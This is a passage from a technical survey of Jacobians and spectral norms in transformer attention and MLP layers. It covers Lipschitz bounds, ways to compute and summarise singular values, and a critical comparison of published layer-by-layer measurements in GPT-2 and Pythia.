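The factor J_LN(x_j) depends on the token that the head reads from. As in an MLP sublayer, it shrinks as the residual stream grows, but here each input token has its own scale, so scaling up one token's vector weakens only the responses to that token. Heads often give a large share of their weight to a few tokens, called attention sinks, and the first token is a common one. Baroni and colleagues found that the first token's vector in GPT-2 medium is about ten times as long as the others. A head with a weight of 0.9 on the first token should therefore pass on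 a change in that token's stream only about a tenth as strongly as it would for another token with the same weight. Attention weights alone can badly overstate how sensitive a layer is to such a token.

### What a same-token measurement leaves out

The causal mask makes the n by n grid of token-pair Jacobians for an n-token prompt zero above the diagonal. With 100 tokens in GPT-2 small, the full Jacobian has 76,800 rows and columns. Of the 10,000 token pairs, 5,050 can be nonzero, and only 100 of these pair a token with itself.

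Those 100 same-token Jacobians are convenient to measure, because each is only 768 × 768 and the full Jacobian at one token, I + J_ii, has the same form as in an MLP sublayer. They include the query term, so they capture how a token's own vector affects the attention weights. But they leave out the response to the content that the head reads from earlier tokens, which is the purpose of attention. In the example above, that response is the stronger one: the Jacobian with respect to the previous token has a largest singular value of 1.14, compared with 0.30 for the same-token Jacobian.

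A more extreme case is a head that puts all its weight on the first token, with W_OV equal to the identity. Its same-token Jacobians are zero everywhere except at the first token, so judging by these alone, the head would seem to do nothing at the other tokens. But a change of length 1 in the first token changes each of the n outputs by length 1. The combined change has length √n, which is also the spectral norm of the whole grid. For 100 tokens, this is 10.

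For the output of one token as a function of all its inputs, the copying terms form a d × nd matrix whose spectral norm is that of W_OV times √(Σⱼ a_ij²). The square-root factor is about 0.91 for weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.1 for equal weights on 100 tokens. It cannot exceed 1, so a spectral norm that grows like √n must come from many outputs attending to the same input.

Averaging over positions hides whether a head concentrates on one token or spreads its attention evenly. The attention weights of one token sum to 1, so the mean norm of the copying term over n input tokens is always the norm of the value matrix divided by n, as *Stochastic Parroting in Temporal Attention* (2026) notes.

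### No global bound for dot-product attention

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the smallest number K such that the output never changes by more than K times the change in the input. For a differentiable function, it equals the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian over all inputs. An MLP after its normalisation has a finite Lipschitz constant if its activation function has bounded slopes, as GELU does. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) proved that standard dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant.

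Their proof sets one token's vector to zero. Its attention scores are then all zero, so its weights are equal and its output is the plain average of the inputs. The query term contains the variance of the inputs, which has no upper limit. For example, take three tokens with one-number vectors 0, 10 and −10, and set both W_QK and W_OV to 1. At the token with value 0, all three weights are 1/3 and the variance is 200/3. The derivative of this token's output with respect to its own input is 200/3 from the query term plus 1/3 from copying, for a total of 67. If the other two values are 100 and −100, the derivative is 6,667. These rates hold only for very small changes in the token's value, because the output is a weighted average and must stay between the smallest and largest inputs.

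Kim and colleagues also show that adding biases to the queries and keys does not make the Lipschitz constant finite. They propose replacing the dot product in the score with the negative squared distance between query and key. If the query and key matrices are the same, the resulting L2 attention has a finite Lipschitz constant for any fixed number of tokens n, with a bound that grows roughly like √n log n.

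Bounding the inputs also solves the problem, and transformers do this with layer normalisation. In GPT-2, every vector that reaches a head lies on an ellipsoid set by the learned gain and bias. The worst case in the proof therefore does not directly apply to GPT-2, although a large variance among the attended vectors still produces a large query term.

### Bounds for inputs of limited length

For inputs of length at most R, Castin and colleagues prove that the Jacobian of one masked head over all n tokens satisfies

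σ₁ ≤ √3 ‖V‖ √(‖W_QK‖² R⁴ (n + 1) + n)

where V is the value matrix and ‖·‖ is the spectral norm. The bound grows like √n. It adds up worst cases for the three terms, using the fact that the covariance C_i has a spectral norm of at most R². For unmasked attention, in which every token attends to all the others, the theorem is the same except that 4n + 1 replaces n + 1.

Castin and colleagues also show that growth like √n is unavoidable for a head whose W_QK has a suitable real eigenvalue. They place one token at a point along the corresponding eigenvector and all the others at a second point on the same line. Nearly all the tokens then attend to the isolated one, as in the example of the head that reads only the first token. The argument holds while n is below about exp(2γR²), where γ depends on the eigenvalues of W_QK. They estimate γR² at 100 to 1,000 for real text in GPT-2 and BERT (a Google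 language model whose tokens also attend to later tokens), so no prompt comes near the limit.

The bound is tight in n, but its constant can be very large. If ‖V‖ is 1 and ‖W_QK‖R² is 100, the bound is about 1,700 for a prompt of 100 tokens. Another bound does not depend on n, but it contains exp(2‖W_QK‖R²), which is about 7 × 10⁸⁶ in the same case.

As all the inputs are scaled up by the same factor, the attention scores spread apart and each token's weight concentrates on a single token. Except for special inputs with ties, the key and query terms then vanish exponentially fast, and Castin and colleagues show that the spectral norm is at most ‖V‖√n in the limit, from copying alone. The general bound is therefore too pessimistic for inputs with very large norms.

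The exponential worst case comes from the softmax. Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues (2024), in *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention*, replaced it with a sigmoid applied to each score separately. If the scores stay bounded, the resulting bound grows only with the average squared length of the inputs. They computed the exact Jacobian norms of both versions at various sequence lengths. Both were far below their bounds, and the sigmoid version had the lower norms when its bias was set to −ln n. The worst-case bounds are therefore poor estimates of the typical size of either Jacobian.

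### Bounds that depend on the attention pattern

The bounds above use only the weights and the lengths of the inputs, although the key and query terms clearly depend on how a head distributes its attention. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, derive a bound that includes this:

σ₁ ≤ ‖V‖ (‖P‖ + 2 ‖Y‖² ‖W_QK‖ maxᵢ ‖M_i‖)

Here P is the n × n matrix of attention weights, Y is the matrix whose rows are the input vectors, and M_i is the Jacobian of the softmax at token i. M_i equals diag(a_i) − a_i a_iᵀ, where a_i is the list of attention weights at token i, so it depends only on those weights. The norm ‖P‖ accounts for the copying term, and the rest of the expression accounts for the key and query terms.

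Yudin and colleagues show that ‖M_i‖ is at most p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the two largest weights. The norm is 0 if all the weight is on one token, 0.18 for weights of 0.9 and 0.1, 0.5 (its maximum) for an even split between two tokens, and 0.01 for equal weights on 100 tokens. The key and query terms can therefore be largest when a head splits its attention evenly between two tokens with very different vectors. Concentrated attention does not make the whole Jacobian small, however, because ‖P‖ rises to √n if all tokens attend only to the same one.

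In ViT-L, a vision transformer with 196 tokens per image, this bound was considerably tighter than earlier ones, averaged over 5,000 images. It can grow faster than √n because ‖Y‖² may be proportional to n, so the bound of Castin and colleagues may still be tighter for long prompts.

JaSMin (Jacobian Softmax norm Minimization) uses the same quantity as a training penalty. For each head and layer, it takes the logarithm of the bound on ‖M_i‖ at the token where the bound is largest, then adds the sum of these terms to the loss. This pushes each attention distribution either towards a single token or towards uniformity. A gentler version penalises the ratio between the bounds for the largest and the k-th singular value, which favours an even spread over at least k tokens.

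Yudin and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller vision transformer, ViT-B, on the CIFAR-100 image set, then attacked it with small pixel changes chosen to cause errors. Under one four-step attack, accuracy was 13.1 per cent without the penalty, 18.9 per cent with the first version and 15.5 per cent with the second. Accuracy on clean images was 91.1, 88.8 and 91.1 per cent respectively. The penalty also considerably reduced the spectral norm of the whole model's Jacobian, while an older method that penalises the singular values of the query, key and value matrices barely changed its average. The gains in robustness are small, and the model still misclassifies most attacked images. These results come from image classifiers without a mask. In a language model, the mask leaves the first k − 1 tokens with fewer than k tokens to attend to, so the ratio version breaks down there.

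### Measurements against sequence length

Castin and colleagues measured how the spectral norm changes with the number of tokens in real models. They used BERT, in its usual form and in a masked version, and GPT-2, pretrained and with random weights. All have 12 layers, 12 heads and d = 768. They took text from *Alice in Wonderland* and a set of news articles and cut 10 non-overlapping sequences for each even length from 2 to 100 tokens. They ran each sequence through the model, recorded the vectors just before an attention sublayer's heads, and computed the largest singular value of the whole nd × nd Jacobian, which includes all token pairs and heads but excludes the skip connection and the derivative of layer normalisation.

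In both versions of BERT and in GPT-2 with random weights, the spectral norm grew roughly like n^(1/4). From 2 to 100 tokens, that is a factor of about 2.7, compared with 7.1 for √n growth. The growth appeared in the first layer of BERT and in the middle layers of the two masked models. Castin and colleagues then built artificial inputs modeled on their proof, with an isolated token and a cluster, and the norm grew like √n. For BERT, the vectors in these inputs were about as long as those from real text. For GPT-2 with random weights, √n growth appeared only with vectors of length 100, far longer than the 27.7 (√768) that real text produces in that model.

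In pretrained GPT-2, by contrast, the spectral norm could grow faster than √n on *Alice in Wonderland*, in both the first layer and a middle one. This does not contradict the bound, because R was not constant. The average length of the normalised vectors changed with sequence length, which Castin and colleagues attribute to GPT-2's learned position embeddings, the vectors that mark each token's place in the prompt. They tested sequences of up to 100 tokens, about a tenth of what GPT-2 accepts, so the growth rate for long prompts remains unmeasured. In any case, spectral norms over all token pairs are comparable between layers or models only if the prompts have the same length.

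## Computing and summarising the singular values

Computing the singular values of a Jacobian at one token is routine. For a whole prompt, the matrix can be too large to store, and some methods that avoid building it compute a different quantity from the one intended. The choice of summary statistic and the order of averaging over prompts can also change the result.

### The exact Jacobian

Deep-learning software computes derivatives by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to each step of a program. One backward pass takes a vector u on the output side and returns Jᵀu, the vector-Jacobian product. If u has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, the result is row i of J. To get all the singular values of a sublayer's update Jacobian at one token:

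1. Run the prompt through the model and record the vectors that enter the sublayer.
2. Run the sublayer by itself on these vectors, with gradient tracking switched on.
3. For each of the d output coordinates at the chosen token, do one backward pass and store the row it returns.
4. Compute the singular value decomposition of the resulting d × d matrix.

For GPT-2 small, step 3 takes 768 backward passes, which the software can run in batches. Step 4 takes some multiple of d³ operations, and 768³ is about 450 million, so a laptop can do it. With d = 4,096, step 4 takes about 150 times as many operations, and each matrix takes up 67 megabytes in 32-bit numbers. Fernando and Guitchounts computed 1,000 Jacobians for each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, which would take about 2 terabytes to store.

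In an attention sublayer, each backward pass returns the derivatives with respect to the current token and every earlier one, so the same 768 passes give all the token-pair Jacobians for one output token. For an MLP sublayer, one can process many tokens in parallel, as Jaca and colleagues did.

Even an exact Jacobian depends on the input at which it is computed. Fernando and Guitchounts passed the last token's vector from each text sample through an isolated copy of the layer, as if it were a one-token prompt. Each head's Jacobian then reduces to W_OV, as it does at the first token of any prompt. The MLP also receives a different input than it did in the original text. Their matrices are therefore exact Jacobians of the layer for a one-token prompt, and they may differ considerably from the same-token Jacobians in context.

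The software also lets users exclude a factor from differentiation. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) does this deliberately and decomposes the resulting detached Jacobian, which is not the true derivative.

### Power iteration

The Jacobian of a whole prompt of 100 tokens in GPT-2 small takes up about 24 gigabytes, and for the maximum of 1,024 tokens about 2.5 terabytes. Power iteration finds the largest singular value without building the matrix. It needs the vector-Jacobian product and also the Jacobian-vector product Jv, which automatic differentiation can compute in a forward pass. The steps are:

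1. Choose a random vector v of length 1, with one entry for each coordinate of each token.
2. Compute u = Jv. Its length is the current estimate of σ₁.
3. Compute w = Jᵀu.
4. Replace v by w/‖w‖ and return to step 2.

Each round multiplies v by JᵀJ, whose eigenvalues are the squared singular values. The ratio of v's component along the second singular direction to its component along the first is therefore multiplied by (σ₂/σ₁)² per round. If σ₂ is half of σ₁, ten rounds reduce this ratio about a millionfold. If σ₂ is 99 per cent of σ₁, 50 rounds reduce it only to 37 per cent of its initial value. The estimate of σ₁ may still be good, because J stretches both directions by almost the same amount, but v is not yet the top singular direction. Stopping early always underestimates σ₁, because J cannot stretch a unit vector to a length greater than σ₁.

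Jaca and colleagues ran 50 rounds of power iteration on the attention Jacobian over all tokens, and Castin and colleagues used the same method to measure how the largest singular value varies with sequence length. Some programs report the quotient vᵀw/vᵀv, which converges to σ₁², so its square root gives σ₁.

To get the top k singular values, one can iterate k vectors at once and make them perpendicular again after each round. The sum of the squared singular values is even easier to estimate. If the entries of z are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected value of ‖Jz‖² equals that sum, so averaging ‖Jz‖² over a few dozen random vectors often gives a good enough estimate.

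### Finite differences

Without automatic differentiation, one can estimate the product Jv from two ordinary runs of the sublayer:

Jv ≈ (f(x + εv) − f(x))/ε

where ε is a small step. There are two traps here.

A forward difference gives Jv but not Jᵀu. Repeatedly computing Jv and rescaling it to length 1 therefore multiplies by J each round instead of JᵀJ. The growth per round then converges, if it converges at all, to the spectral radius instead of the spectral norm. For the matrix with rows (0.5, 4) and (0, 0.5), the estimate after 20 rounds is about 0.53, but the spectral norm is 4.06.

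The error can be larger for a whole prompt. Because of the causal mask, the eigenvalues of the nd × nd Jacobian are those of the same-token Jacobians. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) proves this for a transformer that applies the same layer repeatedly, but the proof uses only the mask, so it also holds for a single GPT-2 layer. The spectral radius therefore doesn't depend on how one token affects another. For the earlier example of a head that puts all its weight on the first of 100 tokens and copies it unchanged, forward iteration gives 1, but the spectral norm is 10.

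*No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) reports spectral norms for every layer of GPT-2 medium and Pythia-410M, estimated by "finite-difference power iteration" with 20 rounds, ten prompts per layer and a step of 0.001. The description doesn't include a transpose step. If there was none, the true spectral norms could be much higher than reported, and a reported value below 1 would not show that a layer shrinks every small change.

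The second problem is rounding. A large ε brings in the curvature of f, but a very small ε increases the rounding error in the estimate. A 32-bit number has only 24 significant binary digits, so adjacent numbers near 3,000 are about 0.00024 apart. If an output coordinate is near 3,000 and ε is 0.001, the difference between the two runs can only be a multiple of 0.00024, and the estimated derivative can only be a multiple of 0.24. Rounding also affects the input. A random direction of length 1 in 1,024 dimensions has entries of about 0.03, so the step adds about 0.00003 to each coordinate, which is too small to change a coordinate near 3,000.

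Such values are plausible in GPT-2, where a few outlier dimensions carry very large activations and the first token's vector is unusually long. For this reason, the blog post *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, which tests a lens built from averaged Jacobians, reports using 64-bit arithmetic for its finite-difference check. Adjacent 64-bit numbers near 3,000 are about 5 × 10⁻¹³ apart. The check's largest relative error was less than one part in a million.

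In 16-bit arithmetic, rounding error can distort finite-difference estimates even at ordinary activation sizes. Jaca and colleagues perturbed a token's starting vector by smaller and smaller amounts and measured the effect in later layers. Below a certain perturbation size ε, the effect stopped shrinking and stayed at about 0.0005, which is the spacing of 16-bit numbers between 0.5 and 1. Dividing this constant effect by ε gives a derivative estimate that grows without limit as ε shrinks. A simple precaution is to repeat the estimate with several values of ε and accept it only where the result is stable.

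### Summarising a spectrum

A Jacobian in GPT-2 small has 768 singular values per token, and most studies reduce them to one or two numbers. The table shows the common summaries of the short spectrum (4, 2, 2, 1, 0).

| Summary | Formula | Value | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm | σ₁ | 4 | All other directions |
| Top ratio | σ₂/σ₁ | 0.5 | Everything after the second value |
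| Frobenius norm | √(Σσᵢ²) | 5 | Whether one direction or many account for it |
| Mean squared singular value | Σσᵢ²/d | 5 | The spread around the mean |
| Stable rank | Σσᵢ²/σ₁² | 1.56 | How the weight below σ₁ is distributed |
| Participation ratio | (Σσᵢ²)²/Σσᵢ⁴ | 2.16 | Most of a long tail of small values |
| Entropy effective rank | exp(−Σpᵢ ln pᵢ), with pᵢ = σᵢ²/Σσⱼ² | 2.72 | How far σ₁ stands above the rest |
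| Condition number | σ₁/σ_d | infinite | Everything between the largest and smallest values |

None of these depends on the singular vectors, so they don't show which directions a layer amplifies.

The names for these quantities vary between papers. Vo and Tong call the largest singular value the "spectral radius" and σ₂/σ₁ the "eigenvalue decay". This ratio is near 0 when one direction dominates and approaches 1 as the top two directions become equally strong. A high ratio therefore means that the sublayer's effect is less concentrated at the top of the spectrum, although Vo and Tong read it as a sign of concentration in a few directions. They found higher ratios for attention than for MLPs in GPT-2, which by this formula suggests that attention is less concentrated, at least at the top of the spectrum.

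The Frobenius norm depends on the size of the matrix, so comparisons between models usually need the mean squared singular value. This is the squared Frobenius norm divided by d, or by nd for a whole prompt, as in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (2025). Its square root is the typical factor by which the Jacobian stretches a random change, here √5 or about 2.24. The spectrum (5, 0, 0, 0, 0) has the same Frobenius norm and the same mean squared singular value, although it amplifies only one direction.

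Stable rank, participation ratio and entropy effective rank are each called "effective rank" in some papers. The stable rank is never larger than the participation ratio, which is never larger than the entropy effective rank, which is never larger than the number of nonzero singular values. The three are equal only when all the nonzero singular values are equal. Dividing the Jacobian by 1,000 leaves all three unchanged, so a layer with a high effective rank may still have almost no effect on the residual stream.

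Stable rank and entropy-based effective rank can differ enormously. *Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry* (2026) reports a median stable rank of 1.18 and a median entropy-type effective rank of 314 for the attention-weight matrices (not Jacobians) of GPT-2 on 1,024 tokens. One very large singular value followed by a long tail of small ones produces this pattern. For artificial attention matrices built only from the singular values of each head's scores, the medians were 27.5 and 95. The real matrices are therefore far more concentrated than the artificial ones by stable rank but far less concentrated by the entropy measure, so a statement that a layer has "low effective rank" means little without the formula.

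The condition number is not meaningful for an update Jacobian, because layer normalisation makes the smallest singular value exactly zero and the ratio infinite. A computer will usually return a very large finite number instead because of rounding error. A full Jacobian can have a finite condition number because of the skip connection, but a single direction that the layer almost deletes, out of thousands, can make it huge.

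### Averaging over prompts

To summarise Jacobians across many tokens and prompts, one can compute the singular values of each Jacobian and then average them, or average the matrices and then compute the singular values. These can give different results. For example, diag(2, 0) and diag(0, 2) each have a spectral norm of 2 and a stable rank of 1, but their mean is the identity, which has a spectral norm of 1 and a stable rank of 2.

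The spectral norm of an average of matrices is never larger than the average of their spectral norms. The effective rank of the average, however, can be higher or lower than the average of the effective ranks. For example, diag(3, 1) and diag(3, −1) each have two nonzero singular values, but their mean, diag(3, 0), has only one.

Studies of how strongly a sublayer amplifies small changes mostly compute the singular values of each Jacobian, then summarise them across inputs. Vo and Tong show box plots over 600 text samples for the spectral norm and 300 for the top ratio. Jaca and colleagues plot percentile bands for each layer, and Garcia gives the mean, maximum and minimum over ten prompts. Fernando and Guitchounts use both orders, computing condition numbers and participation ratios from individual Jacobians, but eigenvalues and the alignment between input and output directions from the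 mean of 1,000 Jacobians. The Jacobian lens averages the matrices first.

Whether to average the Jacobians before or after computing singular values depends on the question. If the same small displacement δ is added to the stream in many prompts, the mean response is the mean Jacobian times δ, because matrix multiplication is linear. Averaging first is correct in that case. The typical or worst-case stretch at a single operating point depends instead on the singular values of the individual Jacobians.

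### Fitting a linear map to activations

Fu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, fitted a linear map to each layer instead of computing derivatives. They collected hidden states from about 2,000 sequences of Wikipedia text in four models: GPT-2 small, RoBERTa-base (an encoder, whose tokens also attend to later tokens), Llama-3.2-1B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. For each layer they put the states before it into a matrix H, with one row per token, and the states after it into a matrix H′. They subtracted the column means and found the matrix T that minimises the squared error of HT ≈ H′. The solution is T = H⁺H′, where H⁺ is the pseudoinverse of H. They then computed the singular values of T.

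The effective rank of a layer Jacobian is the number of its singular values above a fixed fraction of the largest, by default 0.00001. In GPT-2 it was 683, 740 and 728 in the first three layers, fell to 323 in the fourth, and then rose steadily to 756 in the last. Fu and colleagues interpret this as a cycle in which the model compresses information in the middle layers and then expands it again. The rank dipped more gradually in Llama and only mildly in the DeepSeek model, while in RoBERTa it stayed high throughout.

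The pattern depends heavily on the threshold. In the fourth layer of GPT-2, the count ranged from 64 with a threshold of 0.1 to 507 with 0.00000001, while in the first two layers it barely changed. The regression method matters as well. In one comparison, the pseudoinverse gave an effective rank of 43.9 and ridge regression, which penalises large entries in T, gave 86.8, though both reproduced the outputs almost perfectly, with errors of 0.0007 and 0.0011. Two maps can evidently fit the same activations about equally well and have very different spectra. The condition number varied across two orders of magnitude when the data were resampled, and Fu and colleagues advise against using it.

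They also repeated the analysis after passing the states through random cosine functions, which lets a linear fit capture some nonlinear behaviour. The effective rank then stayed high at every depth, and the dip in the middle layers largely disappeared. Fu and colleagues regard the two analyses as complementary, but this result makes it harder to interpret the dip as a loss of information.

The published concentration index is a Gini coefficient, which should lie between 0 and 1, but every value for GPT-2 is negative. The formula assumes singular values in ascending order, so sorting them in descending order would reverse the sign. The share of the output that the linear fit does not explain ranges from 8.9 to 38.4, presumably in per cent, and is highest in the last layer.

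A linear regression of a layer's outputs on its inputs can fit perfectly and still not give the Jacobian. Suppose the activations have a single coordinate, equal to −1 for half the tokens and 1 for the other half, and the layer outputs −1 for any negative input and 1 for any positive input. The regression slope is 1, but the derivative is 0 at every token because a small change in the input does not change the output. Regression describes how outputs differ between tokens, which may be far apart, whereas the Jacobian describes how the output changes when one token's vector changes slightly.

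Attention also makes the regression differ from the Jacobian. If a head copies the previous token's vector, and neighbouring tokens tend to have similar vectors, the regression will attribute some of the copied content to the token's own input, even though the head's same-token Jacobian would be close to zero. Fu and colleagues describe the states as taken after layer normalisation but before the residual connection, which makes it hard to match T to either the update Jacobian or the full Jacobian.

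If the inputs are normally distributed and the output at a token depends only on that token's input, the regression matrix equals the average Jacobian, given enough data. Real activations are not normally distributed, and GPT-2's are probably far from it because of their outlier dimensions.

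## Layer-by-layer measurements in GPT-2 and other models

Two studies report spectral norms for every layer of a GPT-2 model, and their middle-layer values differ by a factor of ten or more. Vo and Tong found values of 15 to 45 in GPT-2 small, while Garcia found values close to 1 in GPT-2 medium. With a norm of 1, a change in the stream changes the layer's update by at most the same amount, whereas with a norm of 30, some small changes in the stream change the update by about 30 times as much.

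### GPT-2 small

Vo and Tong ran GPT-2 small on Tiny Shakespeare, a small collection of text from Shakespeare's plays. They split the text into sentences, cut each to at most 100 tokens to limit computing time, and differentiated each sublayer at the last token. Their Jacobians describe how the update at that token responds to the token's own vector, including the normalisation but leaving out the skip connection.

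Across 600 samples, the spectral norms form a U shape, with high values in the first and last layers and values typically between 15 and 45 in layers 2 to 10. Vo and Tong interpret this as three phases of computation: the first layers extract features, the middle layers refine them in small steps, and the last layers prepare the output. The measurements support the U shape but do not establish this interpretation, because a norm measures only how strongly a sublayer responds to its most effective input, not what the response is for. Many other explanations would fit the same curve. The norms are also measured at the last token of each sentence, which is usually a punctuation mark, so most of the samples probably describe how GPT-2 processes punctuation.

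Vo and Tong suggest that the moderate norms in the middle layers help to prevent vanishing or exploding gradients, but a norm of 15 is not moderate. Gradients travel back through the full Jacobian, whose spectral norm is within 1 of the update Jacobian's, so a sublayer with an update Jacobian norm of 15 has a full Jacobian norm of at least 14. If successive layers amplified the same direction, gradients along it would explode. Something other than the size of these norms must keep GPT-2 trainable.

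Calling the spectral norm the "spectral radius" doesn't affect the numbers, but describing the results in terms of eigenvalues leads to a mistake about deletion. A layer deletes a direction from the residual stream only if its update Jacobian has an eigenvalue near −1 for that direction, not near zero as Vo and Tong write. A singular value of zero means that the sublayer ignores a small change in that direction, and the skip connection carries the change forward intact.

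The paper finds a higher ratio σ₂/σ₁ in attention than in MLPs, and concludes that attention routes information through a few dominant directions while MLPs spread their effect over many. But a higher ratio means that the largest singular value is less dominant, so this contrast is backwards unless the figure shows something other than the stated formula.

Even when interpreted correctly, the ratio of the second singular value to the first gives little information about the rest of the spectrum. A sublayer with singular values of 10 and 9 and zeros elsewhere has a ratio of 0.9 and acts on two directions, while one with a 10 followed by a hundred 5s has a ratio of 0.5 and acts on 101. Comparing how concentrated attention and MLPs are would require the stable rank or the participation ratio, which Vo and Tong do not report.

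### GPT-2 medium and Pythia-410M

Garcia estimated the norms of whole layers as part of a study of which layers one can swap or remove. The estimates cover GPT-2 medium and Pythia-410M, which both have 24 layers. The table gives the mean norm for selected layers, numbered from 0 to 23.

| Layer | GPT-2 medium | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.71 | 14.95 |
| 1 | 1.82 | 1.69 |
| 3 | 1.46 | 4.58 |
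| 5 | 1.45 | 5.10 |
| 8 | 1.28 | 1.53 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| 14 | 0.89 | 4.21 |
| 16 | 0.85 | 1.26 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 4.51 |
| 22 | 0.98 | 10.63 |
| 23 | 2.18 | 12.31 |

In GPT-2 medium, the norm drops sharply after layer 0, declines slowly to about 0.75 at layer 20, and rises again at the end. Only layer 20 had a norm below 1 on all ten prompts. Garcia links the decline to the residual stream becoming more homogeneous with depth, but did not test this.

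Pythia-410M starts out much the same, apart from spikes at layers 3 and 5. Its norms are between 1.05 and 1.53 in layers 6 to 12, then climb unevenly to 12.3 in the last layer. They also vary between prompts, with estimates for the ten prompts ranging from 3.4 to 9.5 at layer 20, so their mean there is only a rough figure.

GPT-2 encodes token positions by adding a learned vector for each position to the input, while Pythia rotates the queries and keys in every attention head by an angle that depends on position. To test the effect of this difference, Garcia trained pairs of small models that differed only in position encoding. In one pair, with 12 layers and d = 512, the norms in layers 2 to 10 were between 247 and 370 for both models, and those in layer 0 were 569 and 666. The position encoding therefore made little difference to the profile, and it probably does not by itself explain the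 contrast between GPT-2 medium and Pythia-410M.

These norms are also hundreds of times larger than those in the middle of GPT-2 medium. Garcia mentions the contrast with pretrained models but doesn't say how the figures were computed, so they may not be spectral norms of the same kind of matrix. They may be Frobenius norms over a whole prompt, which can be large even when the matrix stretches nothing. For example, in a model with d = 512, the identity matrix for 128 tokens has a Frobenius norm of √65,536 = 256. Until the method is known, the numbers from these small models can't be compared with any others here.

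### Norms compared with swaps and removals

Garcia's main experiments allow a rough check of whether a layer's norm reflects its importance. The replacement test overwrites one layer's weights with another's, so one computation runs twice and the other is lost. The interchange test swaps two layers. Garcia then compares the next-token probabilities of the altered and original models using KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. For replacement, Garcia reports the larger of the divergences in the two directions.

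Layer 0 of GPT-2 medium stands out in every test. Its norm is by far the largest, and the replacement distance between it and layer 1 is 2.60, compared with 0.036 for the closest pair, layers 4 and 5. Removing layer 0 cut the average accuracy on six benchmarks from 48 to 30 per cent. On LAMBADA, where a model has to predict the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 49 per cent to zero. Removing layer 5 lowered the average by 1.6 percentage points.

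Among the other layers, the norm predicts very little. Garcia removed layers 3, 4, 5, 6, 13 and 15 one at a time and measured perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text (lower is better), on a set of Wikipedia articles. Each removal raised perplexity by between 5.1 and 6.5 per cent. Removing layer 5, which has a norm of 1.45, raised it least, and removing layer 13, which has a norm of 1.02, raised it most. The most interchangeable layers are not the ones with the smallest norms either. Nine of the ten closest pairs lie within layers 4 to 8, where the norms are 1.28 to 1.47, while the norms in layers 14 to 20 are below 1.

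The last layer might have been a useful second case, since its norm rises to 2.18, but Garcia's statements about it conflict. Garcia reports that 22 of the 23 neighbouring pairs, all except layers 0 and 1, have a distance below 0.10, which would include layers 22 and 23. Garcia also reports that every pair involving layer 23 has a distance above 2.0.

There is no reason to expect the norm of a layer's update Jacobian to closely match how much the model's performance drops when the layer is removed. Removing a layer takes away its update f(x), whereas the Jacobian describes how f(x) changes with x. If a layer added the same vector to every token in every prompt, its update Jacobian would be zero, but later layers might depend heavily on that vector. A layer could also respond strongly to small changes in a few directions and still add very little to the residual stream.

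The order of two layers is a different matter, because here the Jacobian enters directly. If neighbouring layers have the updates f and g, running f before g gives

x + f(x) + g(x + f(x)) ≈ x + f(x) + g(x) + J_g f(x)

and running g before f gives the same sum with J_f g(x) as the last term. Interchanging them therefore changes the output by about J_f g(x) − J_g f(x). Each term is the response of one layer to what the other has added. Replacing one layer by the other changes the output by roughly f(x) − g(x), with no Jacobian factor. Garcia argues that interchange should do less damage than replacement if the norms are below 1. In GPT-2 medium they mostly are not. But a spectral norm is only an upper limit on how strongly J_g acts on the particular vector f(x), and if the two layers compute nearly the same function, the two terms largely cancel.

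In GPT-2 medium, the replacement and interchange tests give similar distances between layers. In Pythia-410M, replacement does more damage than interchange, and the average difference between the two distances for neighbouring layers grew from 0.035 to 0.263 over training. Garcia suggests that the expansive later layers of Pythia-410M magnify the error from a replacement.

Two of Garcia's results count against this explanation. In Pythia-410M, the closest neighbours in the replacement test are layers 20 and 21. Their norms are 4.5 and 9.8, and the error then passes through the two most expansive layers after layer 0. The small models with norms in the hundreds showed no such difference between replacement and interchange, averaged over all the pairs tested, though by the same reasoning they should have shown a huge one. Either the amplification depends mainly on the direction of the error,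 or the norms of the small models are on a different scale.

### Why the two GPT-2 studies disagree

The studies by Vo and Tong and by Garcia differ in almost every choice that could affect a spectral norm.

| | Vo and Tong | Garcia |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 small, 12 layers | GPT-2 medium, 24 layers |
| Function | attention or MLP sublayer | whole layer |
| Skip connection | left out | not stated, probably left out |
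| Tokens | last token only | not stated |
| Text | 600 Shakespeare sentences | 10 varied prompts per layer |
| Method | full matrix, then singular values | finite-difference power iteration |
| Middle layers | 15 to 45 | about 0.75 to 1.8 |

The skip connection is unlikely to be the cause. Garcia does not say whether the derivative includes it, but the full Jacobian of a GPT-2 layer always has a spectral norm of at least 1, and Garcia's means are below 1 in layers 14 to 22. Unless the estimates are badly off, the matrices must therefore be update Jacobians, which exclude the skip connection. Garcia's formulas also imply this.

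A whole layer is also unlikely to have a much smaller norm than its sublayers. Its update Jacobian is J_Attn + J_MLP + J_MLP J_Attn. If the attention part has a norm of 30, the sum can have a norm of 1 only if the MLP cancels almost all of the amplified change, and this would have to happen in every middle layer. Some cancellation may occur in trained models, but probably not this consistently.

If Garcia differentiated over whole prompts, that should have the opposite effect and make the norms higher than those for a single token. The Jacobian of a whole prompt contains the last token's Jacobian as a d × d submatrix, and a matrix's spectral norm is at least as large as that of any of its submatrices.

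Differences between the models may account for part of the gap, because neither study measured the other's model. But the sizes of the weights offer no obvious reason for a tenfold difference. Conjecture's *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals* (2023) compares the norms of the weight matrices across the GPT-2 family and finds that small and medium are similar, both with substantially larger weights than large and XL. The two studies also used different texts. Shakespearean punctuation may be an unusual input, but there is no evidence that it raises the measured norms.

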